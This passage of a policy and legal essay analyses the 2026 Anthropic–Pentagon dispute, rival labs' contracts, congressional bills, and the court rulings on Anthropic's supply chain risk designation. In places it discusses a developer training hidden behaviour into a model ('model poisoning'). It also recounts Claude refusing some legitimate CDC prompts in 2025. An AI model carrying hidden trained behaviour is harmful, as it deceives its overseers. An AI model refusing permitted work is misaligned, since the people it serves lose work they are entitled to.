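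Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, before Anthropic had received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. He may have hoped to rescue an agreement that the armed forces badly wanted. He evidently thought that contract wording could still settle the dispute, which is odd because he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security two days earlier.

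The letter arrived that evening. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it was much narrower than Hegseth's post, since it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Michael announced the same day, March 5, that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic. The company sued on March 9. Later that month, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026), people at Anthropic and advisers to Amodei were privately urging both sides to resume talks. At the time, the armed forces were using Claude extensively in the war with Iran.

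## How rival companies, commentators and Congress responded

A few hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on February 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI had signed a few days earlier, and Google followed in late April. All three companies accepted a version of the "all lawful uses" term. OpenAI and Google also said they had kept the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up, though OpenAI kept them only partly and Google hardly at all.

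### What the other developers signed

xAI put up the least resistance. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on February 23 that the company had accepted "all lawful use" for its model, Grok. If xAI negotiated any limits on surveillance or weapons, they are not publicly known.

OpenAI had accepted similar wording before. According to Semafor, it let the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform use its models for "all lawful uses" after months of internal debate, because it trusted the safeguards built into them. The agreement covered unclassified work, where that wording makes little difference. One source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* expected people to use the models on the platform to make PowerPoint slides faster.

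OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clauses of the classified deal. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The first version of the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by a list of existing laws and directives. Critics found this vague, and The Intercept (2026) called the company's messaging that week muddled.

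On March 2 OpenAI announced stricter wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The two sides specified that the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

Google confirmed its own classified deal on April 28, a day after about 600 of its employees urged the company to refuse. The Next Web reported that the terms permit "any lawful government purpose". *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, in eWeek, quotes wording from The Information in which the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google also agreed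 that it has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and that it will help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who controls the safety filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No mass surveillance | No lethal use without human oversight | Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically |
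| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance, including with bought data | Barred where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
| Google | "Should not" happen on a mass scale without oversight | "Should not" happen without oversight | Google, adjusting them at the government's request |
| xAI | No limit known | No limit known | Not known |

### Do these limits bind the military?

OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to the rules the Pentagon already had. It applies only where another rule requires human control, and the main rule, DoD Directive 3000.09, does not quite require that. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard a commander can meet by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before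 it is developed and again before it is used, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, and in June President Trump ordered it to do so within 90 days.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The published clauses only partly support this, because they give a date for the directive, in a sentence about testing, but not for the "Department policy" that determines when a weapon needs human control. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

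The company puts more weight on its technical arrangements. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on drones or other equipment in the field, operates its own safety filters, and has security-cleared staff working with the users. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting while an enemy jams its radio link. But the cloud arrangement alone would not prevent a model in a data center from picking targets and transmitting them to a weapon.

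An analysis in Semafor argued that Anthropic had no reason to fight, because domestic surveillance by the Pentagon is illegal and "all lawful uses" would have excluded it anyway. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, interviewed in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), explained that this leaves out purchased data. Data brokers sell location and financial records to the military without separating Americans from foreigners, so a model that analyzes the full dataset also analyzes Americans' records. Toh thought this was at odds with the Fourth Amendment, but said that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had directly addressed it.

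OpenAI's March clause covers purchased data, so on the most natural reading it is stricter than current law. It does not cover what the Pentagon learns about Americans incidentally while watching people abroad, because it applies only to intentional surveillance. Still, the Pentagon agreed to it just three days after Hegseth cut off Anthropic for insisting on limits beyond the law. According to Amodei, a phrase about bulk data had been one of the last obstacles in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon.

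OpenAI may also have more practical power over military use than Anthropic did. Anthropic's limits were two sentences in a policy that it had no way to enforce. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters, can update them, and can check for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting its limits. If that is accurate, OpenAI could block a request in the middle of an operation, which is much closer to the veto Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. That power would also be hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, which directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system the armed forces depend on, so the Pentagon would have to change OpenAI's terms or grant an exception.

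Google gave up both kinds of control. The deal's phrase "should not be used for" expresses a shared expectation more than a promise. Its human-oversight qualification seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so the deal might allow mass surveillance under human supervision. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that the company could not stop particular uses and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against both uses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

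### Altman's view of who should decide

Altman defended his deal partly with the legitimacy claim. In an answer on X, reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, he wrote that he did not believe "unelected leaders of private companies" should have as much power as an elected government. He also sympathized with the Pentagon, writing that the AI industry had told officials that its technology would decide geopolitical conflicts and that they were far behind, then refused to help them and called them "kind of evil". Semafor quoted him as "terrified" of a world in which AI companies act as if they had more power than the government.

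In the same session, though, Altman pledged that OpenAI would not take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". Amodei's position on surveillance was similar, and both men reserved the right to refuse something that Congress might permit. An executive who can refuse because he thinks a law is unconstitutional, before any court has ruled, keeps some of the judgment that, under the legitimacy claim, belongs to public officials. The two men differed mostly in how they described their refusals, and possibly in how officials felt about them.

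Altman did not think the government should punish companies that disagreed with it. He called its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", and OpenAI told officials that it opposed the designation. He said he had signed OpenAI's Pentagon deal quickly to calm the dispute before it damaged the whole industry, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). If it worked, he said, OpenAI would "look like geniuses", and if not, people would keep calling the company rushed and careless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its formal designation days later, so the deal did little to calm the dispute.

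At a Morgan Stanley conference that week, Altman went further, saying that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies" and that it would be bad for society if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked whoever was in charge. Gizmodo responded with an article titled *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* OpenAI has customers all over the world, and deferring to elected government does not settle what it should do when two elected governments want different things. In practice, Altman sided with Washington. That is a reasonable choice for an American company, but it rests on national loyalty as well as on democracy.

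### "Contractors have never had a veto"

Nathan Leamer, who runs an advocacy group called Build American AI, wrote the Washington Times commentary that contrasted contractors with officials who answer to voters. His main evidence is that Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant in Michigan during the Second World War without asking to review target lists. He also cites Oshkosh Defense, which builds armored vehicles for the US military and has never publicly hesitated over where they go. In Leamer's view, industry supplies the tools and the people's representatives decide how to use them.

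Ford is an awkward example because it did object, on foreign policy grounds, to how its product would be used. In 1940, while the United States was still neutral, Henry Ford refused to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines because most were for Britain and he would not supply a foreign country at war. The American officials who had arranged the order were annoyed and took it to Packard, which built the engines.

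Contractors also limit how customers use their products more often than Leamer suggests. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, points out that aerospace and cybersecurity firms routinely impose testing requirements and operating limits. Semafor compared Anthropic's weapons limit to the manual for a fighter jet. The comparison only partly works for weapons, because a manual describes what the aircraft can safely do and a commander may decide to exceed those limits in an emergency, whereas a contract term forbids exceeding them. It does not work for surveillance, where reliability was not the main issue.

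Leamer is therefore wrong that suppliers never set conditions. He could say instead that they have rarely set moral conditions on how the American armed forces use equipment after delivery, which seems right. That doesn't settle whether AI developers may set such conditions, because a developer, unlike most suppliers, keeps running or updating its product for years after the sale and is responsible for much more of what the product does.

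Palmer Luckey of Anduril cited a different precedent, Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Google left the project, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Luckey thought that a world run this way would give Silicon Valley executives more power over foreign policy than the president, and he called the result a "corporatocracy". But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, so Google lost influence over the project by leaving.

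Luckey's worry becomes serious if all the suppliers set the same limits. OpenAI described its limits as shared by several other labs, and Google spoke of a consensus. If all four frontier developers had held firmly to a ban on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have had no alternative supplier, and a few executives would in effect have made national policy, even without intending to. In 2026 competition prevented this, because xAI was willing to sell without the limits and the others did not want to be left out.

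Axios posed a case that provides another good argument for the Pentagon. Suppose an AI-controlled weapon could destroy a swarm of attacking drones almost instantly, with a tiny chance of firing on a civilian flight. The developer knows more than the Pentagon about how often its model fails. But deciding how much risk to accept, and to whose lives, is a political judgment, and officials have a better claim to make it than engineers. They would still need an honest estimate of the risk of failure from the developer, and punishing a company that says its model isn't ready makes such estimates harder to get.

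### Refusal and punishment

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations made the case against the Pentagon in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. She started from OpenAI's explanation of its own deal, in which the company said it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but did not expect that to happen. Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away, and the government punished it for trying.

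Duffy took this to mean that a developer's safety terms are only as reliable as the government's willingness to respect them. More than a week before the deadline, a senior defense official had told Axios that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand". A company that declines to sell is not commanding anyone, but a government that punishes it for declining is using public power to get terms it could not get by negotiation.

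Duffy somewhat overstates the point when she says that OpenAI's only means of enforcement is its freedom to leave. OpenAI says it can also refuse requests through its filters, though the government could punish it for that too. The August court ruling against the designation made refusal less dangerous than it looked in March.

She also repeated an observation from Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, that the government had designated no Chinese AI firm a supply chain risk. She inferred that American AI had become riskier for defense contractors relative to Chinese models. However, Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress had already banned certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's, in the defense act for fiscal 2026.

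Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that no developer had to bid for military work, and that a developer who takes public money for a classified system accepts unusual duties. Anthropic's military customers had also come to rely on it. These points would justify requiring a long notice period or guaranteed service during a war, and Anthropic offered something like that, but they do not justify barring the company from unrelated business.

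### "Belongs in Congress"

Daniel Castro, a vice president at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters, thought Congress should set the limits on military AI, rather than either side in the dispute. He called the dispute a procurement disagreement in which each party was entitled to its position, and criticized the threats against Anthropic, but wrote that a company's ethical commitments "are no substitute for public policy". He also wanted the Pentagon to publish detailed doctrine on human control and auditing. Without these measures, he worried, companies would either leave the military market or strip out safeguards to stay in it. Google's agreement two months later to adjust its filters on request looks like a mild case of stripping out safeguards.

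This fits step 1 of the legitimacy claim well, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion. Both camps accept part of it. Leamer wrote that the debate belongs in Congress as well as the executive branch, and Duffy wrote that terms of service should not set the legal limits on war or surveillance.

Castro leaves open what should happen while Congress does nothing. If congressional silence means that the Pentagon may do as it likes and suppliers must help, the executive gets its way by default. If it means that either side may refuse the other, suppliers keep their limits until legislation overrides them. Castro defends a company's right to decline, so he seems to prefer the second reading, which is also closer to how American contract law ordinarily works. But that reading leaves surveillance policy partly in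 the hands of whoever runs the best lab.

### What Congress did

Congress had done little by the time the dispute began. The defense act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days whenever it waived its review of autonomous weapons, and to explain why. Toh called this "the bare minimum". The same act ordered a committee of senior officials to plan for AGI and report by January 31, 2027, but gave it no staff or budget. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the committee's plans. By the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee had met.

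During the February talks, four senators from both parties who lead on defense policy and spending wrote to Anthropic and the Pentagon asking them to keep negotiating. At the end of April, according to Axios, lawmakers were still far from passing any limits on military AI. Advocates had started to suggest some, including a "five-second rule" from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group. The group reasoned that a person with less than five seconds to consider a strike is only a rubber stamp.

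The bills came in June, nearly all from Democrats. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had a bill on military AI, as did Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The most important bill was the one Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8, because the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of its language into the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The committee finished its draft of the NDAA on June 10.

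According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene, and shut it off or take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how each system selected its targets, test systems against opponents who adapt, and track failures and near misses. AI would not be allowed to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credited Kelly with a provision keeping human authority over lethal force.

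A law like this would apply to every developer's contract. A use that breaks a statute is not lawful, so the Pentagon could not rely on xAI's or Google's permissive terms to build a weapon that nobody can switch off. The law would also address the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, since elected legislators would have set the limit.

But the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and did not adopt Anthropic's limit. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. None of the requirements that the Arms Control Association describes sets a minimum time for human review. The office that would test the weapons also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts but found important gaps in the protections for civilians.

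The draft was weaker and less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. This is unfortunate, because the law has a larger gap on surveillance than on autonomous weapons, where the senators could at least build on a Pentagon directive. Duffy told Hendrix that Congress would eventually have to protect Americans' personal data in general, and that AI companies worried about surveillance ought to support this even though it would hurt their business.

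The House draft was lighter, giving the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify which commander is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. The House Armed Services Committee placed this next to a section on deploying AI models rapidly. Trump had already ordered an update within 90 days, so the House version would mostly have specified what to include in a document the Pentagon was due to finish first.

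Democrats' main objection to both versions was the war with Iran, not AI. CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) that they blocked the Senate bill on July 14 in protest at the war. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason. Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) that House Republicans had also arranged to attach a voter identification bill that the Senate did not have the votes to pass. That autumn, the Center for American Progress was still asking for strong AI limits in the defense act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

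No defense act for fiscal 2027 appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill this Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. For now, the main American rule on autonomous weapons is still the Pentagon's own directive, which it can revise without a vote. The developers' contracts still depend on that directive.

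## What the courts decided, March to November 2026

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on March 3, and the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation and blocked the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

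### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global electronics industry would give enemies a way into military networks. The secretary can use it to exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons. Anthropic challenged this designation in a trial court, where it could attack the orders posted online in the same suit. Under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), a company has 60 days from its notice of exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Only that court can review these exclusions, so no trial judge examined the evidence first. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

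The two definitions of "supply chain risk" share most of their wording and differ in a few places.

| | 2010 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
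| What they might do it to | The design, operation, maintenance and so on of a national security system | The same stages, plus disposal, of "covered articles", mostly information technology |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's working | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the article's working |

Each list of misdeeds ends in a catch-all verb, and much of the litigation was about that verb. "Subvert" implies undermining something, so it hardly fits a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. "Manipulate" is broader, because it can mean deceiving someone but can also mean operating something, as a pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft. "Any person" plainly includes a loyal American company, whereas a court would have to stretch the meaning of "an adversary" to include one.

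Congress may, however, have written "any person" in the 2018 law because a saboteur can be a criminal or an angry employee as well as a foreign agent. The law would then cover more people but the same kind of conduct, so the looser wording does not settle the matter.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that stopped the government from carrying out the online orders and the designation under the 2010 law while the case went on. She left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and move to other suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause of the injunction, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

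She issued her final judgment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27. In it she examined the fear behind Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat. Two Anthropic executives had explained under oath why it could not. The company gives the Pentagon or a contractor a finished model that does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot alter that copy, switch it off or read what users type into it. It also cannot patch Claude the way a software firm patches an application, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the replacement on prompts that resemble real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it.

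The government offered no evidence against this account, and its position changed. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he swore a second declaration that discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would train hidden behavior into a future version, which they called model poisoning. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit, in a filing that Law & Crime quoted, that Hegseth's retreat from his original reason was enough to make the designation unlawful.

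Model poisoning is a reasonable concern. It is close to the "secret loyalty" that Hadshar and Davidson described, and tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Lin found the Pentagon's tests adequate because the government had submitted nothing to show otherwise, so the finding is more about the evidence in this case than about the technology. But the concern applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it did not claim that its audit of the Claude software already in use had found anything malicious.

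The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's hostile statements to the press, and an executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation, made sabotage more likely. Lin did not see how stubborn, open bargaining would lead to secret sabotage. By then the government was also discussing sensitive work using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

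### Retaliation and due process

To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that officials punished it for its public statements. The government replied that statements tied to a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin rejected this because Anthropic had been arguing about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and war, which is a matter of public concern. As evidence of motive, she relied on the officials' own words, including the passage where Michael listed the company's dealings with the press among the things that had raised its risk level. She also gave weight to the timing, because the Pentagon had worked under the same usage restrictions for two years and nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute.

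The government said it would have reached the same finding if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the government's lawyers had also said that the Pentagon would fear secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. She inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation even by signing. That inference seems a little too strong, since signing might have made the company look more trustworthy. Her better evidence is that Michael kept negotiating after he wrote his memorandum. Lin concluded that the government would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic once it had punished the company in public.

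The size of the penalty also mattered, because courts give the government more latitude as a customer than as a regulator. Hegseth had forbidden every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, which no ordinary customer can do. His lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban, but he had not withdrawn it. At a hearing, one of them would not answer yes or no when asked whether the government may end a contract solely to silence criticism of the president.

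Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government labeled it a risk. The company learned the reasons only after it sued, and an earlier exchange could have cleared up the mistake about access to deployed models. The Pentagon had also broken the 2010 law's procedures. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent the committees six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

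The government won on a few points. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, ruled for the agencies that had taken no part, and wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued the next day that Lin had underrated the operational problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with her that the words "national security" should not end a court's review, and accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected to a vendor that supplies something the armed forces cannot do without and "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it. Such a vendor does leave the military uncertain about which uses it will allow, and that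 is a good reason to choose another. But Anthropic had offered to leave and to help with the changeover, so Thayer's argument gives little support to penalties that went beyond replacing it.

### The appeals court in April and May

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. It asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 law until the court could rule, but Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

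Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a commentary in the conservative magazine National Review, read the order more narrowly. It argued that a suspension would not have forced the Pentagon to use Claude, so the burden on military operations was smaller than the judges feared, but that caution was still sensible at that stage. This is the better reading, since the judges were deciding only who should bear the burden of waiting.

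At the May 19 hearing, Katsas set aside the insults and the supposed kill switch. "They still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable," he said, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Sharon Swingle, for the government, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Her point is stronger than the sabotage theory because Anthropic, which had two limits in 2026, could want a third in 2027, when the armed forces might depend on Claude even more. Still, a buyer normally deals with that risk through a longer contract or a second supplier.

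Press reports of the hearing gave opposite impressions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) described two judges who doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the panel would rule for Anthropic.

### Fifteen briefs against one

The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs from outside parties supporting Anthropic and one, filed by Thayer, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, investors, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing for themselves. They also included former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers, and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. These former officials and officers had spent careers in the chain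 of command that Hegseth said he was protecting, so their support is some evidence that people can believe firmly in civilian command of the military and still think the designation was wrong. The number of briefs is weak evidence about the legal merits, and it did not sway the majority.

Four technology trade groups, filing as Industry Trade Associations (2026), raised the most practical objection. Contractors had built Claude into their products or used it to write the code for them. In a similar brief in California, trade groups reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members did not know which rules applied to work that Claude had helped produce, and they feared that the government could do the same to them without findings or process.

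In a brief, 149 former judges argued on constitutional grounds that courts must keep the executive within the powers Congress gave it, even when officials cite a national security law (quoted in Above the Law, *Former Judges Practically Begging D.C. Circuit To Do The Right Thing*, 2026). This matters to the legitimacy claim because the officials' authority over Anthropic came from a statute that elected legislators wrote. If Hegseth exceeded the statute, he could not claim a mandate from those legislators.

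In the California case, 38 AI workers warned that the penalties would discourage experts from openly discussing how AI can fail.

### Katsas and Henderson on "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. The fullest account of the reasoning is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on a site that tracks AI litigation.

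Katsas held that under the 2018 law a supplier poses a risk if it might "manipulate" how its product works and so "deny" the user a function, even without a bad motive. Anthropic decides through training what Claude will and won't do, so if it trains Claude to refuse a task, it denies the Pentagon that function. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

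This also made the evidence about deployed models irrelevant to Katsas's argument. Anthropic did not need a kill switch, he reasoned, because it could change Claude's behavior in the next version, and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin had answered the same worry by noting that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new version. In principle it could keep the old one, but a year-old model may be far behind an adversary's, so Katsas is right that refusing every update is not a realistic defense. He is less convincing about why this counts against Anthropic in particular, because the next model from OpenAI, Google or xAI could also refuse tasks.

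Something similar had already happened in 2025, when the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. The episode still fits Katsas's definition, because a developer had trained a model to refuse certain requests and a government user could not get legitimate work done.

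Katsas's reading applies less well to the two limits that started the dispute. Those limits were promises in a contract, so Claude would still have worked for an officer who broke them, unless its training led it to refuse. The majority's definition fits a trained refusal, but the Pentagon had demanded a change to the contract.

In her dissent, Henderson interpreted "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" both describe hostile acts, so she took "manipulate", the catch-all, to mean other deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She reasoned that Anthropic did not fit that definition because it had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. Congress, she wrote, did not aim the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's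 demands or risk the same designation.

Katsas's side has a respectable textual argument. Congress wrote "maliciously" before one verb but not before "manipulate", and it changed "subvert" to "manipulate" when it adapted the older definition. Legislators who change a word usually intend a different meaning. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own words described different threats.

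Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the other reading is too broad. Every developer shapes what its model will refuse, and OpenAI, with its live safety filters, could deny the Pentagon a function more directly than Anthropic could. If that kind of control is enough to make a company a supply chain risk, nearly every AI supplier is one, and the secretary can choose which of them to exclude.

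The law also requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority applied this requirement lightly. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to study every possible use of Claude by every contractor. That is a fair point about administrative burden, but it leaves the requirement with little force against a secretary who wants to act quickly.

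### Notice and free speech in Washington

The majority also rejected the constitutional arguments that had succeeded in California. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

The two rulings conflict less than they may seem to, because the courts reviewed different sets of measures. Lin's included a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The government may have excluded Anthropic because of its refusal and taken the other measures out of anger at its publicity. The D.C. Circuit majority was somewhat generous to the government, however, because the reasons for the exclusion came largely from the same memorandum in which Michael complained about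 the press.

The majority held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to make its determination without first giving Anthropic notice, and to hear the company afterwards. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it received the determination on March 19. The company responded, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3, two weeks after the court heard the case. The majority reasoned that since this challenge failed, an earlier one would not have helped.

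This inference is weak because Hegseth had publicly declared his decision final in February, so his refusal to reverse it in June is little evidence of what an open-minded official would have done in March. In August the same appeals court had ruled that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, should have had notice before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. The majority treated Anthropic's case as more urgent, but the Pentagon had given itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still trying to sign a contract with the company the day after the designation.

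Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the 2010 law, because that law's definition is narrower. Both rulings can therefore stand. Jones (2026), in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, gave the first response from CCIA, a technology trade group that had joined one of the briefs for Anthropic. A week later, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling, arguing that it widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

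### The price of refusing

Neither court had to decide whether a company may rightfully limit how the armed forces use its product. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from it, and the Pentagon did not ask a judge to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. Neither side therefore disputed a modest version of the use form of the legitimacy claim, that the armed forces need not buy on a supplier's terms.

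The litigation was about whether a company that refuses can lose more than the sale. Under Lin's judgment, it loses only the sale. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it can also lose the business of every contractor that would have built its model into Pentagon systems, and it carries an official finding that it endangers national security. That ruling gives a secretary who believes in the use form of the legitimacy claim a way to enforce it against companies that would rather give up the sale. The resulting control is conditional and rests on a law that Congress wrote to protect supply chains.

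The majority deferred to the secretary because, in Krumins and Ligon's summary, it saw weighing the risks of new technology as his responsibility rather than the courts'. It did not rely on the principle that voters' representatives should control military AI. A judge can accept the majority's view without having an opinion on whether Amodei or Hegseth drew the better line on surveillance.

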